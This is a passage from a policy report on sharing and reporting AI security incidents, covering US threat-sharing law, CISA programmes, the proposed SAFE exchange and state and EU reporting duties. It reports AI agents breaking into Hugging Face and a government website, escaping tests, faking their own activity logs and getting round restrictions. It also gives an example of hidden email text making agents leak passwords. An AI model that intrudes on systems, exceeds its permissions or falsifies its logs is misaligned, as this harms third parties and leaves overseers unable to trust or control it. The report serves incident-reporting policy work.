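CISA's analysts can compare a submission with other reports, contact organisations that may be at risk and circulate a warning. The sender can limit how far the information travels by attaching a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention that security teams use worldwide:

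- red, for the people who receive it directly and nobody else
- amber, for the recipients' organisations and any of their clients who need it
- green, for the wider security community but not the public
- clear, for everyone

Suppose a developer discovers that hidden text in emails has made its agents send customers' passwords to an outside server. The developer could label the server's address green, so that any security team can block it, and label the hidden text amber, because other attackers could copy it. The labels are not legally binding, so the developer must trust recipients to respect them.

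A company also has to trust CISA to act on its report. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* reports that in 2024 participants in the partnership complained of mismanagement, slow action on tips and a shortage of technical experts. CISA has since moved its announcement of the playbook to an archive of material that may not reflect current policy. The move does not mean that CISA has withdrawn the playbook, but a company would be wise to ask how CISA now handles AI reports before it needs to send one.

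### What the 2015 Act protects

The Act lets companies share information about cyber threats with the government and each other. It addresses most of the legal worries that keep companies from sharing, though each protection has limits.

| Worry | What the Act provides | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Nobody can sue a company for sharing information in the way the Act requires | Customers can still sue over the attack itself |
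| Competition law | Rivals may exchange threat information and help each other stop attacks | Rivals still may not fix prices or divide up markets |
| Public-records requests | The government does not have to release the information under the Freedom of Information Act | A court may still order the company to hand over its own records |
| Regulators | Agencies may not use the information to take enforcement action against the company | Agencies may learn the same facts from another source |
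| Loss of secrecy | Sharing does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection | A recipient may still leak the information |

To qualify, a company must share for a cybersecurity purpose and must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. This can be a lot of work for an AI company, because the evidence of an attack on a chatbot may be spread across thousands of customers' conversations, and the company has to separate the attacker's words from everyone else's.

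A company that shares information with the federal government is generally protected from lawsuits only if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's system, which accepts emails, web forms and automated submissions. An engineer who instead phones a contact at another agency may unknowingly give up this protection.

### Which information about AI qualifies

The Act covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" (ways of detecting or blocking an attack). Indicators include security vulnerabilities and methods of getting past a security control, as well as the technical traces that ISAC members exchange. But the information must concern a threat to the security of a computer system or the data in it. The Act also excludes actions that only break a consumer product's terms of service.

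These definitions fit some AI cases much better than others. The table applies their wording to several examples, and a court might disagree with the table about the middle ones.

| Information | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The address of an intruder who copied part of a model | Yes | An ordinary break-in |
| Hidden text that makes an agent leak passwords | Probably | It gets past a security control and exposes data |
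| Accounts that copy a model by distillation | Unclear | The copier has ordinary access and may only be breaking the terms of service |
| A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon | Unclear | It defeats a safeguard, but the danger is to people rather than to a computer system |
| An unreleased model's ability to help make a weapon | Probably not | Nobody has attacked anything |
| A recruitment model that marks women down | No | There is no security threat |

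The hostname that connected OpenAI to the Hugging Face intrusion would almost certainly have qualified, because it helped identify the source of a break-in. It should not matter that the intruders were AI agents with no human directing them.

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. He told Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he could make a good argument that the Act's existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, but that the Act would "absolutely" benefit from new ones for threats such as distillation attacks. That argument may not satisfy a cautious company lawyer, because if the definitions turn out not to cover a jailbreak, the company could lose every protection in the first table.

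### Expiry and renewal

At the start of December 2026, the Act was in force but due to expire on 11 December. Congress passed it for ten years and has since extended it for short periods through spending bills.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expires |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress revives it until 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | The Act expires again |
| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signs a renewal until 30 September 2026 |
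| September 2026 | Congress extends it until 11 December 2026 |

After Congress first revived the law, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) warned companies to prepare for another lapse, which came in January. According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, the February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry, so companies that had kept sharing regained their protection. They could not have known this when deciding whether to share.

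The latest extension, described in September in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026), added a little over two months. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reported that on 8 December the House introduced another spending bill that would extend the Act again. The bill would fund the government until 19 March.

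Few people in Washington oppose the Act itself. The Trump administration wants to renew it for several years, and banks, utilities and other industries want it renewed until 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible. He told Roll Call that he would support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, says Paul is confusing the Act with the agency that has the same initials, CISA, whose contacts with social media companies angered Paul. Paul will lose the chair in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate.

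It is unclear how much sharing the lapses have prevented. In *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026), Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs said that some organisations stopped sharing entirely in 2025 until the protections returned. Daniel, whose members share all the time, had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. Both could be right, because a company with an established programme has already paid its lawyers and knows its partners, while a company new to sharing, as most AI developers are, has an easy reason to wait.

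### What happened to the automated exchange

The government's experience with ordinary cyber threats shows that legal protection may achieve little without other incentives. In 2016 CISA opened Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that lets computers exchange indicators and defensive measures as soon as somebody submits them. Participants include companies, ISACs, federal agencies, state governments and foreign partners.

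In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of AIS participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators had fallen by 93 per cent. The inspector general's follow-up report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), added figures for the next two years.

| | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
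|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 188 | 304 | 135 | 88 | 105 |
| Participants outside the federal government | 155 | 252 | 117 | 71 | 87 |
| Indicators and defensive measures shared | 1.7 million | 12.0 million | 0.8 million | 1.1 million | 10.3 million |

The recovery in 2024 came almost entirely from one company, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March. It supplied 89 per cent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83 per cent of those in the collection for federal agencies. All other participants together contributed roughly 1.5 million indicators, not much more than the total for 2023.

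The 2022 collapse also had one main cause. A federal agency that the auditors did not name stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system to AIS. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the federal collection shrank from about 9.5 million indicators in 2021 to about 414,000 in 2022.

The auditors also blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants. It stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explanation, and at least one major organisation learned of the service only through its own research. The auditors repeatedly tried and failed to interview CISA's senior managers about this decision. CISA also could not tell them what AIS cost in 2021 and 2022. It later put the average running cost at $1 million a month, or about $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants.

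The 2015 Act was in force throughout this period, so a change in legal protection cannot explain why participation nearly tripled and then fell by two-thirds. Free riding probably explains part of the weakness, because anyone who joins AIS gets the public collection, even if they share none of their own discoveries.

Some companies did stop sharing when legal protection lapsed, which suggests that they need it even if it is not enough to make them start. AIS is only one of the channels that the Act protects, so companies that left may have kept sharing through an ISAC or a commercial service. AIS may also reach far more than 105 organisations, because a participant can be an ISAC that forwards warnings to its members.

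The number of indicators is also not a good measure of how much AIS helps, because an address that attackers are using today is worth far more than one they have abandoned. The private participants the auditors spoke to in the follow-up said AIS was useful, but only ten of the 135 organisations the auditors approached gave any feedback, and none of the ten was a federal agency.

### The AI-ISAC

The White House proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the centre, which would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. A hospital or power company could then hear about an attack on an AI model it uses, even though it does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

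The plan had made little progress by 3 February 2026, when Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, spoke about it at an industry conference. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that he called it an "ongoing policy dialogue". A memo setting out several options was still moving through the government, and Andersen did not know when the centre would open. He said the government did not want to duplicate what companies had already built and was looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership.

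The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened since. In July 2026, a year after the Action Plan, Gekker and colleagues still treated an ISAC for AI as something to be built. The Hugging Face intrusion that month was the kind of event the centre could have helped with.

Andersen's concern about duplication is reasonable because the Forum and MITRE both run exchanges. But neither can warn every critical industry the way the government can.

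The US government organises much of its security work by sector, and it does not officially class AI as a critical infrastructure sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report from August that recommends adding AI, with CISA as the lead agency. The designation would open federal services to AI companies and settle which agency they should call.

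CISA's role seems to be shrinking for now. The White House has set up an AI task force that works with critical infrastructure operators on AI security, and CISA is not part of it. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted its absence in October. A month later CISA was still missing, and experts warned that the task force might struggle to work with operators without it (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). CISA knows these companies and runs the channels they already use. An AI-ISAC led by CISA's parent department would depend on those relationships.

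The centre would also face the problems that weakened AIS. If it protected its members but didn't require them to share information, most might only receive it. The centre could easily rely on one or two contributors, since only a few developers see attacks on the leading models. If the 2015 Act lapsed again, the centre's members could immediately lose their protection.

### Flaws in AI and software flaws found by AI

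Several other federal projects have names or descriptions that suggest they collect AI flaws, but they deal with quite different things.

| Project | What it concerns | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Database under H.R. 9333 | Flaws in AI systems | Proposed in a bill |
| AI threat fusion centre | People misusing AI models, for example to make weapons | Proposed in an article |
| Gold Eagle | Flaws in software, with AI helping to deal with them | Announced by August |
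| Task force's reporting plan | Attacks that use AI against banks, energy companies and emergency services | Under discussion in November |

In the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. Those flaws would be a matter for Gold Eagle because Artifactory is ordinary software. The agents' tendency to escape from tests is a flaw in an AI system and would belong in the database. The intrusion would be more relevant to a fusion centre if a foreign government had deliberately used the same models to attack Hugging Face.

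#### A national database of AI flaws

H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting and tracking flaws in AI. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), which Representative Deborah Ross offered in June, defines a flaw much as Longpre and colleagues do. The definition does not require an attacker or harm, so the recruitment model that marks women down could go into the database even though the 2015 Act does not cover it.

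Under the bill, NIST would first bring together companies, researchers, civil society groups and other agencies to agree on definitions of nine terms. These include "vulnerability", "hazard" and "incident", which people in the field currently use in conflicting ways. The participants would also work on how to measure severity, what a standard report should contain and when to make a flaw public.

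NIST would then either build a new database or adapt an existing one. It could run the database itself or hand it to a university or research institution, such as Carnegie Mellon, which already runs CERT/CC. For incidents, the bill would only have NIST consider a tracking process and assess whether it would be useful and worth the cost.

The bill provides no protection from lawsuits, no safe harbour for researchers and no guarantee of confidentiality. If a developer reported a flaw in its own model, a journalist could request the report from NIST under the Freedom of Information Act. NIST might be able to withhold it as confidential business information, but the developer could not be sure of that before reporting the flaw. The database would therefore probably depend on reports from outside researchers, who often want to publish anyway but would risk legal threats from developers.

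It would also need staff, but the bill sets aside no money, and NIST already has trouble keeping up with ordinary vulnerabilities. Daniel told Roll Call that NIST now adds context to only some of the software vulnerabilities it records, and he blamed cuts to staff and funding. Each report of an AI flaw would take more work because AI flaws are harder to confirm.

NIST would have three years after the bill became law to report to Congress on its progress. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

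#### The fusion centre proposal

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a fusion centre for AI, where different organisations would combine what they know about a threat. Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, is mainly concerned with states and other capable groups using AI models to make weapons.

Hersman's main example is a dispute between the government and Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. Anthropic objected that the government had acted over only a narrow jailbreak, and restored access on 30 June after the two reached an agreement. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game", in which the two sides made up rules as they went because they had no common set of facts.

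Hersman expects the next such crisis to involve biology, where she thinks the two sides are even less prepared. Cyberattacks are common, and companies and agencies have established ways to share at least the unclassified information about them, but she says no equivalent exists for biological attacks, which are rare. A developer may know that its model can help an expert modify a virus but not whether anyone dangerous is trying to do it.

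Other groups have made similar proposals. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants a single federal point for information about AI risks, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants the government to share national security intelligence with leading developers. These proposals show that many specialists see the same gap, but none has yet been tested on the practical problem of getting secret information to the people who could use it.

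#### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is a government programme for coordinating the repair of software vulnerabilities. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch or protect first. That would be valuable because no company can deal with every new vulnerability at once.

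Gold Eagle emphasizes patching, so it is probably of little use for flaws in AI models, which often have no patch. A bank could learn from it that the software around its AI assistant needs an update, but probably not that a new jailbreak works on the assistant itself.

The White House task force's plan also concerns attacks carried out with AI. On 12 November its members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Such an attack may reveal how criminals are misusing a model, which would interest the model's developer. But the victim often cannot tell which model the attacker used, as Hugging Face found in July.

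### What the government tells developers

The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted thought it was more important for governments to warn developers than for developers to warn each other. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign group plans to steal a model, or which accounts the group uses, long before the developer notices anything.

Developers can already get some of this information. AIS is free, CISA publishes alerts, and in April 2026 the White House promised to tell companies what it knew about foreign distillation campaigns. But Daniel said CISA had issued fewer alerts over the past year, again because of cuts.

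The most useful intelligence is often classified. Under the 2015 Act, the government has procedures for sharing classified indicators with people in the private sector who have security clearances. CISA maintained 1,991 of these clearances in 2024, up from 1,819 in 2023, but they cover every industry. Clearances are generally open only to US citizens, and the leading developers employ many researchers from other countries.

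Someone with a clearance may still be unable to use the information. When CISA's analysts copy part of a classified indicator into a new one, they give the new one the same classification. Suppose an agency learns from an informant that a weapons programme is asking AI models about a particular way of growing a bacterium, and it briefs one cleared employee at a developer. That employee knows what to look for, but cannot put the method into a filter that uncleared engineers maintain, or ask them to search the company's logs for it.

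The agency could instead give the developer an unclassified list of suspicious accounts. The developer could close them, but it would not know why they were dangerous and could not recognise new ones. A fuller explanation might let the developer find dozens more, but it could also reveal that the weapons programme has an informant.

Developers can see what the accounts asked and how the model answered, which the agency usually cannot. Combining this with the agency's evidence requires the developer to be willing to talk to the government, and Hersman thinks trust is running low after the order of 12 June. A developer that discovers a serious jailbreak now has to consider that reporting it might lead the government to take the model offline. The 2015 Act restricts how regulators may use what companies share, but it may not cover jailbreaks.

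## The SAFE proposal for confidential reports with deadlines

Companies decide for themselves whether and when to tell CISA, MITRE or the Frontier Model Forum about an incident. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would remove most of that choice for its members. Members would have to warn the organisations affected, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days and usually publish a first account within 30 days. As of September 2026, SAFE was still a draft with no way to receive reports.

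The draft comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that the chip maker NVIDIA launched on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion. The alliance's members mainly contribute open-source security tools. Contributors from NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face worked on the first version of SAFE. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, published that version for comment on 4 August, according to its *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

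### What members would have to report

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists three kinds of event that members would agree to report:

- an AI system gets into or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation
- an AI system breaches confidential information
- an AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission

All three concern what an AI system does. A recruitment model that marks women down would not qualify, and neither would a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon. SAFE is therefore much narrower than FLARE-AI, but it covers the kind of incident that fits least clearly into the Forum's three categories.

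The draft also states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". An agent's belief that it was in a simulation may explain an incident, but its operator would still have to report it, and would not need to establish what the agent believed first. Anthropic offered this explanation for its first three intrusions five days before the draft came out, and withdrew it in September after testing it.

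Members would also report certain near misses. Muncaster (2026) writes in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects these to be the most valuable reports. Suppose an agent finds a password and tries it on a supplier's server, which rejects it. Nobody was harmed and there is nothing to patch, so neither a newspaper nor the CVE list would mention it. But another company that runs the same agent would want to know, because its own supplier's server might let the agent in.

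How well SAFE works depends largely on which near misses count. A duty to report every failed attempt to cross a boundary could overwhelm it with trivial cases, as the Frontier Model Forum warns.

### The evidence

The draft would require members to preserve nine categories of evidence after a reportable event, according to *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026) by TinyFish, a company that makes AI agents. The table gives examples of this evidence and what an investigator might learn from each.

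| Evidence | What an investigator might learn |
|---|---|
| Prompts | What the operator told the agent to do, and what it told the agent about its surroundings |
| Agent traces and tool calls | What the agent did, in what order |
| Identities, permissions and credentials | Which accounts the agent used, and whether anyone had given it access to them |
| Human approvals | Whether a person allowed a particular step |
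| Configurations, and versions of the model and its safeguards | Whether other companies run the same set-up |
| Third-party dependencies | Whether a supplier's mistake removed a safeguard |

It may be that no single company has all of this information. A developer may have the model's written reasoning, while the deployer has the list of permissions and a cloud company has the network logs. This is a good reason for the draft's broad membership, which would include developers, deployers, cloud and testing companies, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. A hospital, for example, could join SAFE, though it cannot join the Forum's exchange.

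Reviewers would examine the whole system around the model. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that reviewers would check whether a cloud, testing, data or tool supplier had undermined a control that everyone assumed was working. This kind of failure occurred in Anthropic's first three intrusions.

SAFE would then look for failures that recur across members and recommend ways to prevent them. To keep agents from reaching real systems by accident, the draft suggests blocking all outgoing connections by default, listing the targets an agent may attack, getting an independent check that the test environment is isolated, and stopping the agent automatically when it is unclear what it may do. A list of permitted targets could have protected the real company that Claude attacked because it shared a name with a fictional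 one. SAFE might also publish tests and detection rules that other organisations' software could use directly.

### One incident against the clock

The table uses the Medicare breach to show what the deadlines could change, assuming that they all run from 12 August. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by then. Cybersecurity Dive reported the 72-hour deadline, and Axios reported the others.

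| Deadline in the draft | Date in this case | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible: notify the affected organisation | 12 August | Emailed Services Australia on 10 September |
| 72 hours: notify customers of a credible data exposure | 15 August | Reported no evidence that the agent had reached personal information, so this step might not have applied |
| Four business days: send SAFE a confidential report | 18 August | Had no such body to report to |
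| 30 days: publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 11 September | Published its account on 28 September |
| 90 days: report on repairs | 10 November | Described its planned changes on 28 September |

Services Australia could have learned of the breach 29 days sooner. It would then have had a month to confirm the vulnerability and brief ministers before OpenAI published. SAFE could also have warned other members in August that an agent assigned to ordinary research had broken into a government website when it couldn't get the data it was looking for.

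The deadlines would not have shortened the 54 days or so before OpenAI noticed. They might even discourage companies from searching their old records thoroughly, since each discovery would start a new set of deadlines. Requiring companies to search for incidents at regular intervals would reduce this problem.

The publication deadline is also weak, because it is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", according to Cybersecurity Dive. A company that has broken into a government system can nearly always get legal advice to delay publication. This makes the four-day confidential report more important, because other members could still benefit from a warning in the meantime.

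### Who would run SAFE

The draft calls for independent governance that represents every part of the industry, with no single company or type of company in control of the findings. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". This should reassure developers who fear that a report will lead the government to take a model offline. But an observing agency may still learn enough to open its own investigation, so it is important to settle how much observers would see.

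The main change since August is that NVIDIA handed the alliance over to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, as The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports. Many AI companies buy NVIDIA's chips, and some compete with its models, so they had reason to hesitate before sending it accounts of their worst failures. The Linux Foundation is more neutral between companies, but much of its funding comes from technology companies, including members of the alliance.

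After the handover, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. Visitors could read the draft, comment on it and apply to join the alliance, but they could not file a report. The alliance had not set a date for opening the exchange.

### The aviation model

SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which pilots and air traffic controllers have used since the 1970s to report mistakes and near misses. For example, a pilot who misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude can report the mistake without waiting for someone else to notice it.

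The table compares the two systems, drawing mainly on TinyFish's account of ASRS.

| | ASRS | SAFE | Who could supply what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral holder of the data** | NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules | The alliance, now under the Linux Foundation | The alliance, by appointing an outside body |
| **Removal of identities** | NASA removes the reporter's identity before anyone else sees the report | A principle in the draft | The alliance, at least for some members |
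| **Limited immunity** | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waives penalties for inadvertent violations reported within ten days | None | Regulators for their own penalties; legislators for lawsuits |
| **Reports received** | More than a million | None | Members, once the exchange opens |

ASRS has received a million reports over about 50 years, an average of at least 20,000 a year. TinyFish attributes this volume to ASRS removing each reason a sensible person might have for not reporting. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. According to TinyFish, no reporter's identity has ever leaked.

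SAFE could copy this procedure, but it would protect a large developer much less than it protects a pilot. A description of an agent's abilities might be enough to identify its developer, whereas almost any pilot could have flown at the wrong altitude. Removing names should work better for deployers, because many companies run similar agents.

Immunity is harder for SAFE to copy. The FAA can waive its own penalties, but AI incidents have no single regulator. OpenAI faced a subpoena from one state's attorney general after the Hugging Face intrusion and a parliamentary inquiry in Australia after the Medicare breach. SAFE's members could promise not to sue each other over what they reported, but only a law could stop a victim outside the exchange from using a SAFE report in court.

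According to TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, the draft leaves regulators and affected parties with all their legal rights, so records that members preserve for SAFE could become evidence against those members. This is a serious objection, but a company that expects a lawsuit after a major break-in usually has to preserve its records anyway. SAFE would create the most new legal risk for near misses, where a company could otherwise delete the logs without anyone objecting. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 might protect a member that shared an intruder's address, but probably not one that described what its own agent had done wrong.

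SAFE's supporters also combine ASRS with flight recorders, a different part of aviation safety. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA told Axios that he thinks of an agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, as its flight recorder. Flight recorders mainly serve official accident investigations, in which airlines must hand over the data. ASRS relies on voluntary reports, and its waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. Most of the incidents SAFE would require members to report are closer to accidents, because an agent has already got into someone's system. Even an exact copy of the ASRS waiver might therefore protect only reports of near misses.

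### Whether deadlines would help or deter

The German wiki hijacking is a good argument for deadlines. OpenAI had no deadline for disclosing it and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Under SAFE's rules, a member in the same position would have had to file a confidential report within four business days.

Deadlines that bind every member also reduce the disadvantage of being the only one to disclose, but only if members believe the others are reporting too. If SAFE caught a member hiding an incident, it could probably do no more than expel that member, and SAFE would then learn even less.

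In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, proposes combining voluntary reporting with a legal duty to make timely reports of some incidents to an independent body. The legal duty would also apply to companies that declined to join an exchange. California, New York and the European Union already impose some duties of this kind.

One objection is that deadlines force companies to publish before they understand what happened. Anthropic's experience partly supports this. It published its July account far sooner than SAFE would require and had to correct it on 9 September. But SAFE's 30-day deadline, 23 August, would also have fallen before the corrections.

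Still, the early post did much more good than harm, because it let other developers start searching their own tests. Anthropic had to retract an interpretation of Claude's behaviour, which a "preliminary factual report" could leave out. The draft's 90-day update is about repairs, so members would also need a clear duty to correct earlier mistakes.

The other objection is that companies will refuse to join. SAFE has no formal safe harbour, and the alliance is relying on the security industry's habit of sharing threat intelligence. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but this is weak evidence because the people most likely to object had not joined the alliance. The habit also may not carry over, because a bank that warns its ISAC about an attack is reporting as the victim, while a SAFE member would often have to admit that its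 own agent had attacked somebody else.

### Which developers have joined

The alliance had more than 120 members when it published the draft, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Microsoft was a founding member and Amazon joined in August, so at least two of the Forum's six members are also in the alliance. Mistral is in the alliance too, as is SpaceXAI, which does not belong to the Forum. Joining the alliance does not commit any of them to SAFE's deadlines, which are still proposals.

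OpenAI and Anthropic were still outside the alliance in September. Google was also absent at the launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, SAFE would lack some of its most important reports, since their agents caused the incidents that the draft seems designed for. Members could still report what those companies' agents did to them, as Hugging Face could have done in July, but they would not have the developer's records of the agents' activity.

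Before the draft came out, they had already decided not to join, so their absence does not show that deadlines put them off. The Stack reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the danger of people turning open-weight models into weapons, and called for mandatory safety testing of all models. The alliance promotes open-weight models as tools for defenders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do support Akrites, another Linux Foundation project, which coordinates fixes for vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*. They are evidently willing to work through the foundation on flaws in other people's software.

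## Reporting duties in California, New York and the European Union

Joining SAFE is voluntary, but some governments legally require developers to report incidents. According to Wei and Heim, China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted such requirements for general-purpose AI by November 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to California's. The American laws cover very few events, and a California official concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion. The EU's duties are broader, but as in the American states, the information goes mostly to public authorities and not to other companies that may be exposed.

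### Who must report what, and when

California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models that are capable enough to pose "systemic risk". These developers can sign a code of practice that explains how to comply. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or decide who gets credit.

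| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Article 55 and the code | EU: Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Developers of frontier models | Developers of models with systemic risk, which the EU presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| **What they report** | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, with the same definition | Serious incidents | Serious incidents |
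| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days |
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National market surveillance authorities |
| **Regular publication** | Anonymised annual summary | Annual report by the new office | None | None |
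| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by member states |
| **December 2026** | In force since January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Depends on high-risk rules that the EU has moved to postpone |

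SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gets into, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

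Only the last kind can occur without any harm.

A report to California can be very short. The developer has to give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in a "short and plain statement" and state whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to.

The penalty for not reporting applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A company with $20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to $600 million under the EU's Article 55.

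The EU's definition of a serious incident includes harm that is less extreme. It covers death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use and sex discrimination breaches EU law, so a recruitment model that marks women down could fall under Article 73, but it would not have to be reported to California's Office of Emergency Services.

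The code of practice sets deadlines for developers' first reports under Article 55. They have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Developers then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the code. Meta refused, but it still has to comply with Article 55 and must show in some other way that it does.

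### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

California's definition had its first serious test in the summer of 2026. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

The agents had injured nobody, so only the category for deceptive models could have applied. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined its conditions shortly after the intrusion, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions to complete a test with stolen information, but in July outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide this. The deception also had to occur outside a test designed to provoke it. That condition was arguably met, since this test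 was meant to measure hacking ability. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the intrusion had done limited financial damage and fell far short of an event that kills dozens of people.

Evidence published in late August, after Snow had given the state's view, strengthens the case for deception. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Snow's conclusion may still be correct because of the condition about catastrophic risk, but a definition that depends on such questions is poorly suited to a basic reporting duty. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company may need an investigation to establish whether a model deceived it, while a report is meant to give the authorities the information to start one.

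There is little evidence yet on whether developers obey the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the intrusion, and only he can sue for penalties under SB 53. An earlier allegation concerned a different part of the law. Fortune (2026) reported that in February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own published safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

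The intrusion changed some companies' and officials' positions. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November, advisers to the state recommended wider incident reporting, mandatory outside oversight and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the intrusion.

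### A stolen model and a jailbreak campaign

Two hypothetical cases show how differently the laws work.

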